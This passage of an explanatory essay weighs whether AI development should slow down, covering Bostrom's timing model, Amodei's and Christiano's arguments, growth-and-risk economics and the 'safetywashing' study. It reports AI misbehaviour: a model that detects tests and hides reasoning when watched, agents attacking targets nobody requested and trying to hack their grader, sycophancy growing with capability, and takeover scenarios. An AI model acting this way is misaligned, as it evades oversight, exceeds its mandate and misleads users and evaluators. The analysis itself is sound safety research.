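Other preparation depends more on having the right systems to study than on having more time. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can only work on its predecessors and guess which lessons will carry over, so Bostrom assumes moderate progress. Once they have AGI, they can probe it, restrain it and use it as a research assistant. He therefore assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the pre-AGI rate, and very little after that. *The Checklist*, an essay on what a developer would have to get right, similarly assumes that if adequate safeguards exist for the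 most powerful systems, it will probably be because AI sped up safety research.

If progress follows this course, a year of delay is worth far more after AGI becomes possible than before. In many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But his advice depends heavily on the burst of progress, which he assumes and no one has measured.

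He also models the case where developers can test the system as they go. In that model, a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This works better than any pause of predetermined length, provided that the people in charge follow the results. But such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

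Real tests may be less informative than these. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. Researchers can learn more about future dangerous systems from a more capable model, but that model may also be better at recognising tests.

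Models below human level may also be of limited use for learning about more capable ones. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, according to Reed (2026). That is a reason to want time with the real system, as Bostrom does, but it's also worrying, because researchers would be learning the most important lessons from a machine that can outwit them.

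### Why Amodei changed his mind

In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter that asked AI developers to pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls thinking this made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment seemed to him like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

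That is a good argument about alignment research. Suppose models worth studying arrive in 2025 and dangerous ones in 2028. If developers had slowed down for two years in 2023, the useful models would have arrived in 2027 and the dangerous ones in 2030, still three years apart. Slowing down after 2025 would have lengthened the interval. But the argument mostly doesn't apply to preparation that needs time rather than better models. Governments could have used two more years to write laws and train inspectors even if there was nothing to learn from the models available then, and Amodei himself asked Congress for regulation in 2023.

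By September 2026 Amodei wanted developers to slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly, he thought, because AI was helping to build its successors, and its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also alarmed him. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

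The answer to his old question had also changed. He now called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if they used that time to work on alignment. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him.

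Amodei proposed measures short of a halt. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its competitors did.

Whether a year or two would be enough depends on how fast preparation reduces the danger. In the worked example, moving the step from year 5 to year 7 cuts the chance of failure from 35.4% to 30.8%, a modest reduction. If research halved the danger every year instead of every ten years, the same two years would cut it by three quarters. Amodei's claim requires a rate close to the faster one. That rate is possible if current models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough, but he gives no estimate.

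Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that learning with high confidence how to align a superintelligence would take many years. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, doesn't believe a year or two would be enough, even with AI to help researchers. The group wants a delay much longer than America's lead over China, so it would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, the group would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

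In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first, that a pause would mean forgoing AI's benefits, and that it's possible to build AI safely. He also rejects the idea that developers are rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology, and that the right choices can make it very small.

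Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. The complaint is basically fair, because a risk can depend heavily on people's choices and still be large after they have made the best ones.

### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and was until recently head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety, in Toronto in November 2026, he said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals control events on Earth and nobody can stop them. He expects people to be more careful than that, but still considers the risk exceptionally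 high. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

He acknowledged that these are subjective opinions, with no model behind them and no similar past events to compare. His dates are also very early, with a high risk of takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

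AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, had recently shifted his view. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his argument that mathematics advanced more through AI in October than it had in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way, though he conceded that the field is messier and depends more on scarce computing power.

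Christiano also worries that a company might be unable to slow down later. Suppose it builds a very powerful system and holds it back because it seems unsafe. He thinks there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. The company would then be racing against whoever obtained it, possibly someone who cares less about safety, and waiting would become too risky. He also doubts that current methods of risk assessment would detect problems in time. So he would probably slow development now, until developers and governments have the security, governance and risk management to slow it when that matters most.

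This is a serious difficulty for Bostrom's plan to move quickly at first and pause late in development. The late pause may be the most valuable one, but a developer can't use it without secure computers and trustworthy oversight, which take time to build. This holds even if Christiano's dates are much too early. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at 3% can still want the security and oversight in place first, though they would have less reason to slow development in the meantime.

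Christiano also does not count on a theoretical breakthrough. His own research organisation is looking for a fundamentally different approach to alignment, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

### The overhang argument

Some opponents of a slowdown argue that it would make the eventual jump in capability more dangerous by creating an overhang, which is a gap between the AI systems developers could train with the available computing power and the ones they have trained. Suppose a law freezes the size of the largest training run for five years, while the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. When the law expires, developers have 32 times as many chips as they did at the start. They could then make five years' worth of progress in one jump, and society would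 miss the intermediate models from which it might have learned what to expect.

The jump would be even worse if researchers spent the five years finding more efficient training methods. These would accumulate along with the chips, and nobody could be sure how capable the next model would be.

How much builds up depends on what the law restricts. A freeze on large training runs leaves chip production and research untouched, while a limit on the computing power used for AI research also slows discoveries. In Lifland's model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. If developers always waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would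 come about two months later. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that a pause achieves little if the research behind the next model continues.

The argument also assumes that chipmakers would keep expanding at the same rate. They build factories to meet demand from AI companies, which would have less reason to buy chips if they weren't allowed to train larger models. These companies would still need chips to run existing models, so a long freeze would probably leave some overhang, but less than the simple calculation implies. Regulators could also raise the limit in stages instead of all at once, though they would have to resist pressure from companies that had waited years for the freeze to end.

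Even if capabilities jumped suddenly after a freeze, they would normally still arrive later than without one. The overhang could make preparation less effective, because people would have had more years but fewer useful models to study. In the worked example, five extra calendar years might then add only two or three years' worth to $S$. That would still lower total risk if the background risk is 0.2% a year. The overhang argument is therefore a good reason to design a slowdown carefully, but a much weaker reason to go as fast as possible.

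### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, so that people alive today might gain a great deal from having it soon. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful launch they would face only the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching immediately gives them a longer expected life than never launching whenever

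$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

That is true for any risk below about 97%. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives instead of many centuries, the limit would fall to about 33%.

Comparing launching an AI system now with never launching it overstates the case for launching now, because people could also launch it later. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, the best delay is usually a few years, and longer if the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. Very fast safety research favours an early launch because the system is soon safe enough, and very slow research also favours one because waiting reduces the risk only a little.

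The worked example shows why he is so much less patient than someone who wants to minimise existential risk. An average of 40 years left means roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If that replaces the 0.2% background risk, the best date for the step moves from 42 years away to about nine. Both calculations assume the same danger from AI and the same pace of preparation. The date moves because the 2.5% is the risk that an individual dies during a year of waiting, whereas the 0.2% is the risk that humanity ends.

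His result also depends on whose lives are at stake and how much they value the distant future. Old or ill people should prefer an earlier date than young, comfortable people. People unwilling to risk their remaining decades for a chance of living for centuries should prefer a longer wait. If medicine stopped ageing without AGI, waiting would be much less risky. Bostrom describes a case in which people could then wait through 50 years of further safety research with less risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today.

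In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. But Bostrom limits his claim to the interests of people who already exist. In the preface to the forum version, he says that he set aside the question of which date minimises existential risk, and that a full answer would have to consider other important factors. His calculation treats human extinction as the deaths of everyone alive and gives no weight to the generations who would never be born.

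Slowing down also wouldn't postpone every benefit of AI. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could keep using the current ones, which businesses and scientists have barely begun to exploit. Delay would postpone only the benefits that more powerful systems would add, which could be enormous if those systems cured ageing and fairly modest if today's models could provide most of the same benefits.

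The calculation is very different when it includes future generations. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" showed that even very long delays to technology can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. Suppose that humanity could flourish for a billion years. A ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of that future, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose as much, on average, as a ten-million-year delay. Starting earlier gains nothing if the end also comes earlier by the same amount. For someone who gives future people equal weight, even the 42-year wait in the example is a small loss, provided it makes the step safer.

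## Whether faster economic growth lowers the total risk

The worked example above assumed that the danger from everything except AI stays at 0.2% a year. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell model what would make that rate rise or fall, and they use the model to argue that faster technological progress typically lowers total risk. Aschenbrenner wrote the 2019 draft and 2020 working paper alone, and Trammell joined him for the 2024 and 2025 revisions.

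They start from the premise that society would still be at risk if technology stopped advancing. Several countries already have nuclear weapons and would keep them. The yearly risk would stay above zero, so a catastrophe would eventually happen. Aschenbrenner wrote in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety".

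### Why richer societies might become safer

The economy in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft makes consumption goods, $C$, and safety goods, $H$, such as laboratory protection or arms treaties. The hazard rate is

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, C_t^{\,\epsilon} H_t^{-\beta}$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and $\beta$ measures how strongly safety goods lower it. Aschenbrenner's illustrative values are $\epsilon = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.3$. With these values, doubling both consumption and safety goods raises the hazard rate by about 7%, so a society that always spends the same share of its income on safety becomes more dangerous as it grows. To keep the hazard rate level while consumption doubles, it would have to make about two and a half times as many safety goods.

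Richer people have a reason to do that. An extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one, and economists use $\gamma$ to measure how quickly the benefit falls as people get richer. Someone who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar if $\gamma$ is 1, and a quarter as much if it is 2. When $\gamma$ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be, however much a person consumes. As people approach that ceiling, they gain much more from living another year than from buying another car.

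The economist Charles Jones illustrates this with numbers in a paper discussed below. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year and values an extra year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. Doubling everyone's consumption raises that ratio from 6 to 13 if $\gamma$ is 2, but only to about 6.7 if $\gamma$ is 1. With a high enough $\gamma$, a growing economy therefore moves workers and scientists into safety work, even if people care little about the distant future.

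At first, consumption grows faster than the willingness to pay for safety, and the hazard rate rises. Later, that willingness catches up and the hazard rate falls towards zero. Aschenbrenner calls this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution rises as poor countries industrialise and falls once they are rich enough to care about clean air.

#### When the risk never falls

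In the draft's main case, where $\epsilon$ is larger than $\beta$, the curve turns down only if $\gamma$ is above 1. Otherwise people don't move to safety quickly enough, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run. Most empirical estimates put $\gamma$ above 1.

Even very cautious people can fail, though, if the world is too fragile. In the model, a larger population makes the economy bigger, which raises the risk, but it also produces more ideas about safety. Nothing can contain the risk if

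$$\frac{\epsilon - \beta}{\beta} > \frac{\alpha\lambda}{1-\phi}$$

The right-hand side is the long-run percentage growth in output per person, through new ideas, for each 1% of population growth. Aschenbrenner cites a plausible range of 0.5 to 2. If the value is 0.5, an $\epsilon$ of 0.75 and a $\beta$ slightly below 0.5 make catastrophe inevitable, even if nearly everybody works on safety.

He found this case "surprisingly possible" but lacked good data on safety spending to rule it out. He set it aside, partly because nothing anyone did in that case would change the outcome. That makes sense for someone deciding what to do, but his optimistic result therefore applies only if the world is not that fragile.

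Aschenbrenner and Trammell show that even when a catastrophe is certain, faster growth can shorten the expected time until it happens if $\gamma$ is below 1. Technological progress then brings the catastrophe closer without raising the total risk, which is already 100%.

### Why speed helps

The 2024 revision uses a simpler hazard function:

$$\delta_t = \bar\delta\, A_t^{\,\alpha} x_t^{\,\beta}$$

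$A$ is the level of technology, which also determines how much people could consume, and $x$ is the share of that potential consumption they choose. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. Here $\alpha$ measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the inequality above.

Suppose a stage of technology carries a 0.1% risk each year. The total risk is about 10% if the stage lasts a hundred years, but only about 5% if people get through it in fifty. Faster progress therefore lowers total risk as long as a safer stage follows and the danger comes from having the technology rather than from developing it quickly. Faster growth also means that people sooner become rich enough to want strict safety rules.

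Aschenbrenner's draft simulates thirty years of faster growth, in which the population grows by 2% a year instead of 1%. The chance of long-run survival rises from 19.3% to 20.8%. The faster growth raises the hazard rate early and lowers it only much later, so for centuries afterwards, anyone measuring that rate would conclude that the faster growth had been a mistake. A temporary boom that leaves nobody permanently richer lowers the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points.

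In the simulation from 2024, the hazard rate peaks about 25 years from now and humanity has a 65% chance of survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The other simulation also puts today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, but it gives humanity only a 19% chance. Because the results differ so much, the size of these figures means very little, and the useful result is the direction of the effect.

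The 2024 simulation also requires people to sacrifice a lot for safety. Its formulas imply that a century after the peak, they would be giving up at least 70% of what they could consume. Even then, the hazard rate would eventually fall by only about 0.4% a year, taking some 170 years to halve. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Aschenbrenner and Trammell think this greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation, but the real effort is still far below what the simulation requires.

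They say their paper is not an argument against regulating dangerous technology, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by hastening "the day when regulation is severe". *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay whose full title calls acceleration the solution to AI risk, cites the paper's 2025 revision to support the idea that faster may be safer. The paper supports that idea best if growth does lead to strict regulation.

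### Jones's gamble

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks when the benefits of AI would justify a risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with the average of about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everybody. Total risk would be lowest if nobody used AI, but Jones wants to know how many years of growth are worth the danger.

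Let $g$ be the growth rate, $\delta$ the yearly risk, and $v(c)$ the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption $c$. One more year of AI gains $g$ and costs $\delta \times v(c)$, so people should continue until

$$v(c) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. It is now worth about six.

| $\gamma$ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
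|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If $\gamma$ is 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If $\gamma$ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, because by then they have much more to lose and less to gain.

The result is extremely sensitive to the yearly risk, which Jones says he made up. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, people should stop when a year of life is worth five years' consumption. They passed that point long ago, so they should never start, whatever the value of $\gamma$. No one can estimate the danger of a future AI system to within a factor of two, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to allow one.

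Differences in consumption help explain why sensible people disagree about whether to use the AI. If $\gamma$ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption, and would want to use the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so the answer depends on whose consumption counts.

#### How longer lives change the answer

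Jones then treats the danger as a step risk. The table below gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting. In the columns for longer lives, AI halves the death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
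| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies very little extra risk, because people quickly reach the ceiling on how good a year can be. Longer lives justify far more risk because they add years of life, which is also what extinction would take away, so the gain doesn't shrink as people get richer.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the maximum acceptable risk. When $\gamma$ is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite, discounting the future much less in Jones's model lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they double. Part of that increase occurs because lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. With a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50%.

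Like Bostrom's limit of 97%, these high limits come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. Jones acknowledges that delaying until safety work has reduced the danger may be best, but he leaves this option out. He also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, and they would set lower limits.

Later work has filled some of these gaps. A forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to include a pause. Its author reported an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version some delay is best in certain cases. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a rational person would devote substantial resources to reducing the risk of extinction from AI, and would sometimes prefer that nobody built such AI.

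Jones's paper shows that people might reasonably accept a higher total risk in exchange for wealth or longer lives, but it doesn't show that faster progress lowers total risk. Only Aschenbrenner and Trammell's model directly challenges the claim that faster progress raises total risk.

### Applying the models to AI

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's main result is about speeding up every technology equally, including the protective ones, but a better AI model speeds up research much more than lawmaking.

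They give an example of how badly this can go. Suppose that the hazard rate rises with technology $A$, while safety improves with the passing of time and nothing else:

$$\delta_t = \frac{A_t}{(1+t)^2}$$

In one example, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever if technology grows slowly, as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, but no chance if it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$. Real safety work falls between this example and the balanced case, since AI can speed up some of it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that if transformative AI could arrive soon, even several years of prioritizing safer technologies could be quite valuable.

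#### A single dangerous step

The argument for speed works best when the danger comes from technologies that already exist. *Book review existential risk and growth*, a forum post, objects that it is much less convincing for a transition, and building superhuman AI may be one. Aschenbrenner and Trammell examine this case by letting the hazard rate also depend on how fast technology advances, raised to a power $\zeta$. If progress doubles in speed, the yearly risk is $2^\zeta$ times as high but each stage takes half as long, so the risk of getting through it changes by a factor of

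$$2^{\zeta - 1}$$

At $\zeta = 1$, speed doesn't change the total risk because each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, as in Jones's model. At $\zeta = 1.5$, doubling the speed raises the risk by about 41%. The second case is more likely for AI if developers learn from each system before building the next, because faster progress leaves them less time to learn.

If a society is already paying for safety in the best possible way, faster progress lowers risk unless $\zeta$ exceeds $1 + \beta/(\gamma - 1)$, which is 5 with the values from the 2024 simulation. But this result depends on protection that covers many dangers at the same cost as one. For example, a city needs only one system to test wastewater for new viruses, however many laboratories there are, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. AI safety involves both kinds of protection. A method for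 detecting deception might work on many models, but evaluators still have to test each new model.

The 2025 revision is more cautious about speed. According to Aschenbrenner and Trammell's new abstract, the rate of technological growth that minimises risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains why there can be a limit. If danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, going faster adds risk from the experiments themselves, and beyond some point this outweighs the benefit of leaving other dangers behind sooner. The best rate is still above zero as long as any existing technology is dangerous, but an economy can keep growing at that rate while its AI companies slow down.

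The possible gain from speed is also small compared with the danger that people fear from AI. In the 2024 simulation, a ten-year leap multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011. Suppose humanity also faces a one-time 10% chance of catastrophe from AI. If the leap raised that chance to 11%, because people had less time to prepare, the benefit would disappear. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly doubts that the argument for speed works if AI makes the peak in risk high enough, and suggests lowering the peak by spending more on safety without slowing growth.

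The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to the earlier model. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, he argued that the model attributed the most worrying risks to consumption, when technology plausibly drives them. The 2024 revision largely addresses this objection by making the hazard rate depend on technology.

#### Who chooses how much safety to buy

In both models, a single planner weighs everybody's survival against everybody's consumption. A company would lose its own future in a catastrophe, but it has little financial reason to count everyone else's losses. Aschenbrenner concedes in his draft that the world is unlikely to spend the right amount, because protection against extinction benefits every country, including those that don't pay for it. He defends the planner as a rough guide to what good institutions could achieve with an impatient public.

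Greater wealth may not stop countries from spending on dangerous technology. In a forum discussion of the 2019 draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that fear of being conquered or outcompeted can drive such spending at any level of consumption. A rich country that fears a rival has more money for weapons as well as for safety. The Cold War superpowers were far richer than any earlier states and built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads.

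Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that bad policy could reverse their result, but they think the failure would have to be "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. That standard is hard to meet when risks build up over centuries, but a single decade of bad policy would be long enough if the dangerous step comes within the next few years.

The benefits of wealth also arrive slowly. A reader in another copy of the same discussion pointed out that faster growth appears to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years in Aschenbrenner's graphs, while many people expect the outcome of AI to be decided within 20 to 100 years. At 2% growth, people become about 10% richer in five years. If $\gamma$ is 2, the value they put on a year of life rises from 6 to about 6.7 times their consumption, which is too little to change safety policy much. Growth of 10% a year would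 raise it to about 10.5 over the same five years, but an AI system capable of producing that growth might already be dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe.

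## Whether more capable AI systems behave more safely

In the growth models, people become safer because they buy more protection. AI systems might also become safer without extra spending on safety, because more capable systems would make fewer mistakes and better understand what people want. If this were true of every danger, capability gains would reduce the need for separate safety work.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think that greater capability makes AI systems safer with respect to only some dangers. The intelligence that helps a model avoid failures also lets it do more damage, whether it acts destructively by itself or follows a malicious person's orders. They borrow philosophy's old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. A person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind, and the same may be true of an AI system.

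A model that makes fewer mistakes per decision can still make more mistakes in total if people use it for more decisions. Suppose a hospital's new model makes half as many mistakes per decision as the old one, so the hospital lets it make four times as many decisions. The model's mistakes double. Patients are still better off if the doctors who used to make those decisions were wrong more often than the model is. A model that pursues a goal nobody gave it is a different problem, because greater skill makes its plan more likely to work.

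### Safety research that also raises capability

Researchers usually turn a safety goal into a score and then try to raise that score. If it rises partly because their work also made the model more capable in general, the increase doesn't show that the model is safer overall, since greater intelligence can help or harm.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, in which a model must flag inputs unlike anything in its training data. They plotted image-recognition models' accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, against how well the models detected anomalies. The detection score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random anomaly as stranger than a random ordinary image. Guessing scores 50% and perfect detection 100%.

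More accurate models generally detected anomalies better. A team could therefore report progress on this safety measure just by training a better classifier, although its model would be no safer than expected for its accuracy. Even if the trend continued to perfect accuracy, the detection score would be only about 88%, so the model would still rate the ordinary image as more anomalous in about one comparison out of eight.

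Further gains require methods that improve detection at a given level of accuracy. One of them, Outlier Exposure, trains detectors on a wide variety of real anomalies, which makes them much better at detecting kinds that were not in the training data.

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to improve what they call the safety-capabilities ratio. Suppose method A adds five points to the detection score and leaves accuracy unchanged. Method B adds six points but also raises accuracy, and on the usual trend that accuracy gain alone would have added four of the six. Method B therefore adds only two points beyond what a better classifier would bring, compared with method A's five. The word "ratio" is loose, since safety and capability have no common unit. In practice, researchers are supposed to measure both and, ideally, leave general ability unchanged.

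Some safety methods reduce capability. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs designed to fool it, lowered the accuracy of image classifiers and made them considerably more expensive to train. The method didn't speed up AI progress, but most real-world image classifiers at the time didn't use it.

Learning from human preferences has the opposite effect. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Since people prefer intelligent answers, this training makes the model better at summarising, answering questions and writing code. What developers call "human values" can then amount to general competence. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest teaching models about more lasting values instead, such as knowledge and friendship, which contain less information about how to do ordinary tasks.

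They see a similar mixture in truthfulness, which combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (having the right amount of confidence in an answer). Accuracy is a general capability, so a researcher who wants to improve safety without speeding up AI development would do better to work on honesty and calibration.

Capability research can also improve safety by accident. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general data before it learns a particular task, was mainly meant to improve performance, but it also made models more robust. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest that a system able to plan further ahead might act more prudently and avoid steps it can't reverse, though they offer no measurement of this.

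### What the safety tests of 2024 measured

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how far common safety tests overlap with general capability. They first collected each model's scores on 12 tests of general ability, which covered things like mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. If $B$ is the table of scaled scores and $PC_1$ contains the weights, then model $i$ has

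$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

For 26 chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation across all twelve tests. It ranged from −7.56 for a tiny Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

They then ran the same models on safety tests, scored so that higher meant safer, and compared the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the more capable model always does better on the safety test, and −100% means it always does worse. For comparison, the general ability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. The math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 81.5%.

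| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understands long passages (used in research on supervising stronger models) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognises everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Gives conversational answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
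| Resists prompts written to bypass its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −87.5% |

About half of the safety tests mostly tracked general capability. A company could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, then advertise the higher scores as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. In their example, Google DeepMind reported results on part of a bias test called BBQ as a safety measure. That part correlates 76.8% with capability, and the test's creators had included it only as a contrast to the part that measures bias.

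A high correlation is still partly good news for anyone asking whether more capable systems are safer. A model that repeats fewer myths is safer to consult, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should spend less time on problems that will probably fade as models grow, and more on those that will remain.

The negative results need careful interpretation. Models score higher on WMDP the less dangerous knowledge they have, so more knowledgeable models were almost bound to do worse. With only 26 models, a correlation between about -39% and 39% could easily be due to chance, and the results for human-written jailbreaks and Discrim-Eval both fall in that range. More capable models tended to rank lower on MACHIAVELLI, but the differences between models were small.

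Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is the most informative of the negative results because it is a behaviour and it became clearly worse with capability. The correlation was almost the same, −65.6%, among models that hadn't been trained to be pleasing chat assistants, which suggests that this training doesn't explain the result.

ETHICS tests whether a model recognises a moral consideration, while MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy test what it tends to do. In these results, moral knowledge rose with capability, but good behaviour did not. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring, because they found that plausible verbal arguments predicted the correlations poorly.

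Their results for calibration show how easily such arguments fail. Researchers use two common measures of it. One of them, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with the accuracy of chat models. The other, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5%. Let $c$ be the model's stated confidence and $p$ the share of answers it gets right when it states that confidence. The Brier score is then

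$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

and lower is better. The first term measures calibration, but the second depends only on how often the model is right. Suppose that one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09. Someone comparing the two by Brier score would credit the better-informed model with more self-knowledge than it has.

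These correlations come from the models of 2024, which are very weak by present standards, and most of the tests consisted of answering questions. The correlations could also change as training methods change. If developers found a good way to train sycophancy out of their best models, for example, the correlation between capability and sycophancy could reverse.

### Agents that exceed their task

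Question-answering tests reveal little about agents, which carry out long tasks and can do harm along the way. An agent might attack targets nobody asked it to, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Greater capability can increase the number of attacks an agent completes even if it attempts no more of them, because more of its attempts can succeed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older and a newer model each try to attack a forbidden target in 30% of simulated runs. If the older model succeeds in 20% of its attempts and the newer one in 90%, they complete attacks in 6% and 27% of runs, respectively. The newer model completes more attacks because it is more capable, not because it tries more often. That difference matters to researchers who want to reduce the attempts, but completed attacks harm victims either way.

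An agent that makes fewer ordinary mistakes than its predecessor, such as misreading instructions, can still have a habit of exceeding its instructions, and can cause more damage when it does. Tests before release may reveal this habit, but good results are less reassuring if the agent can tell that it is being tested.

### The dispute over capabilities externalities

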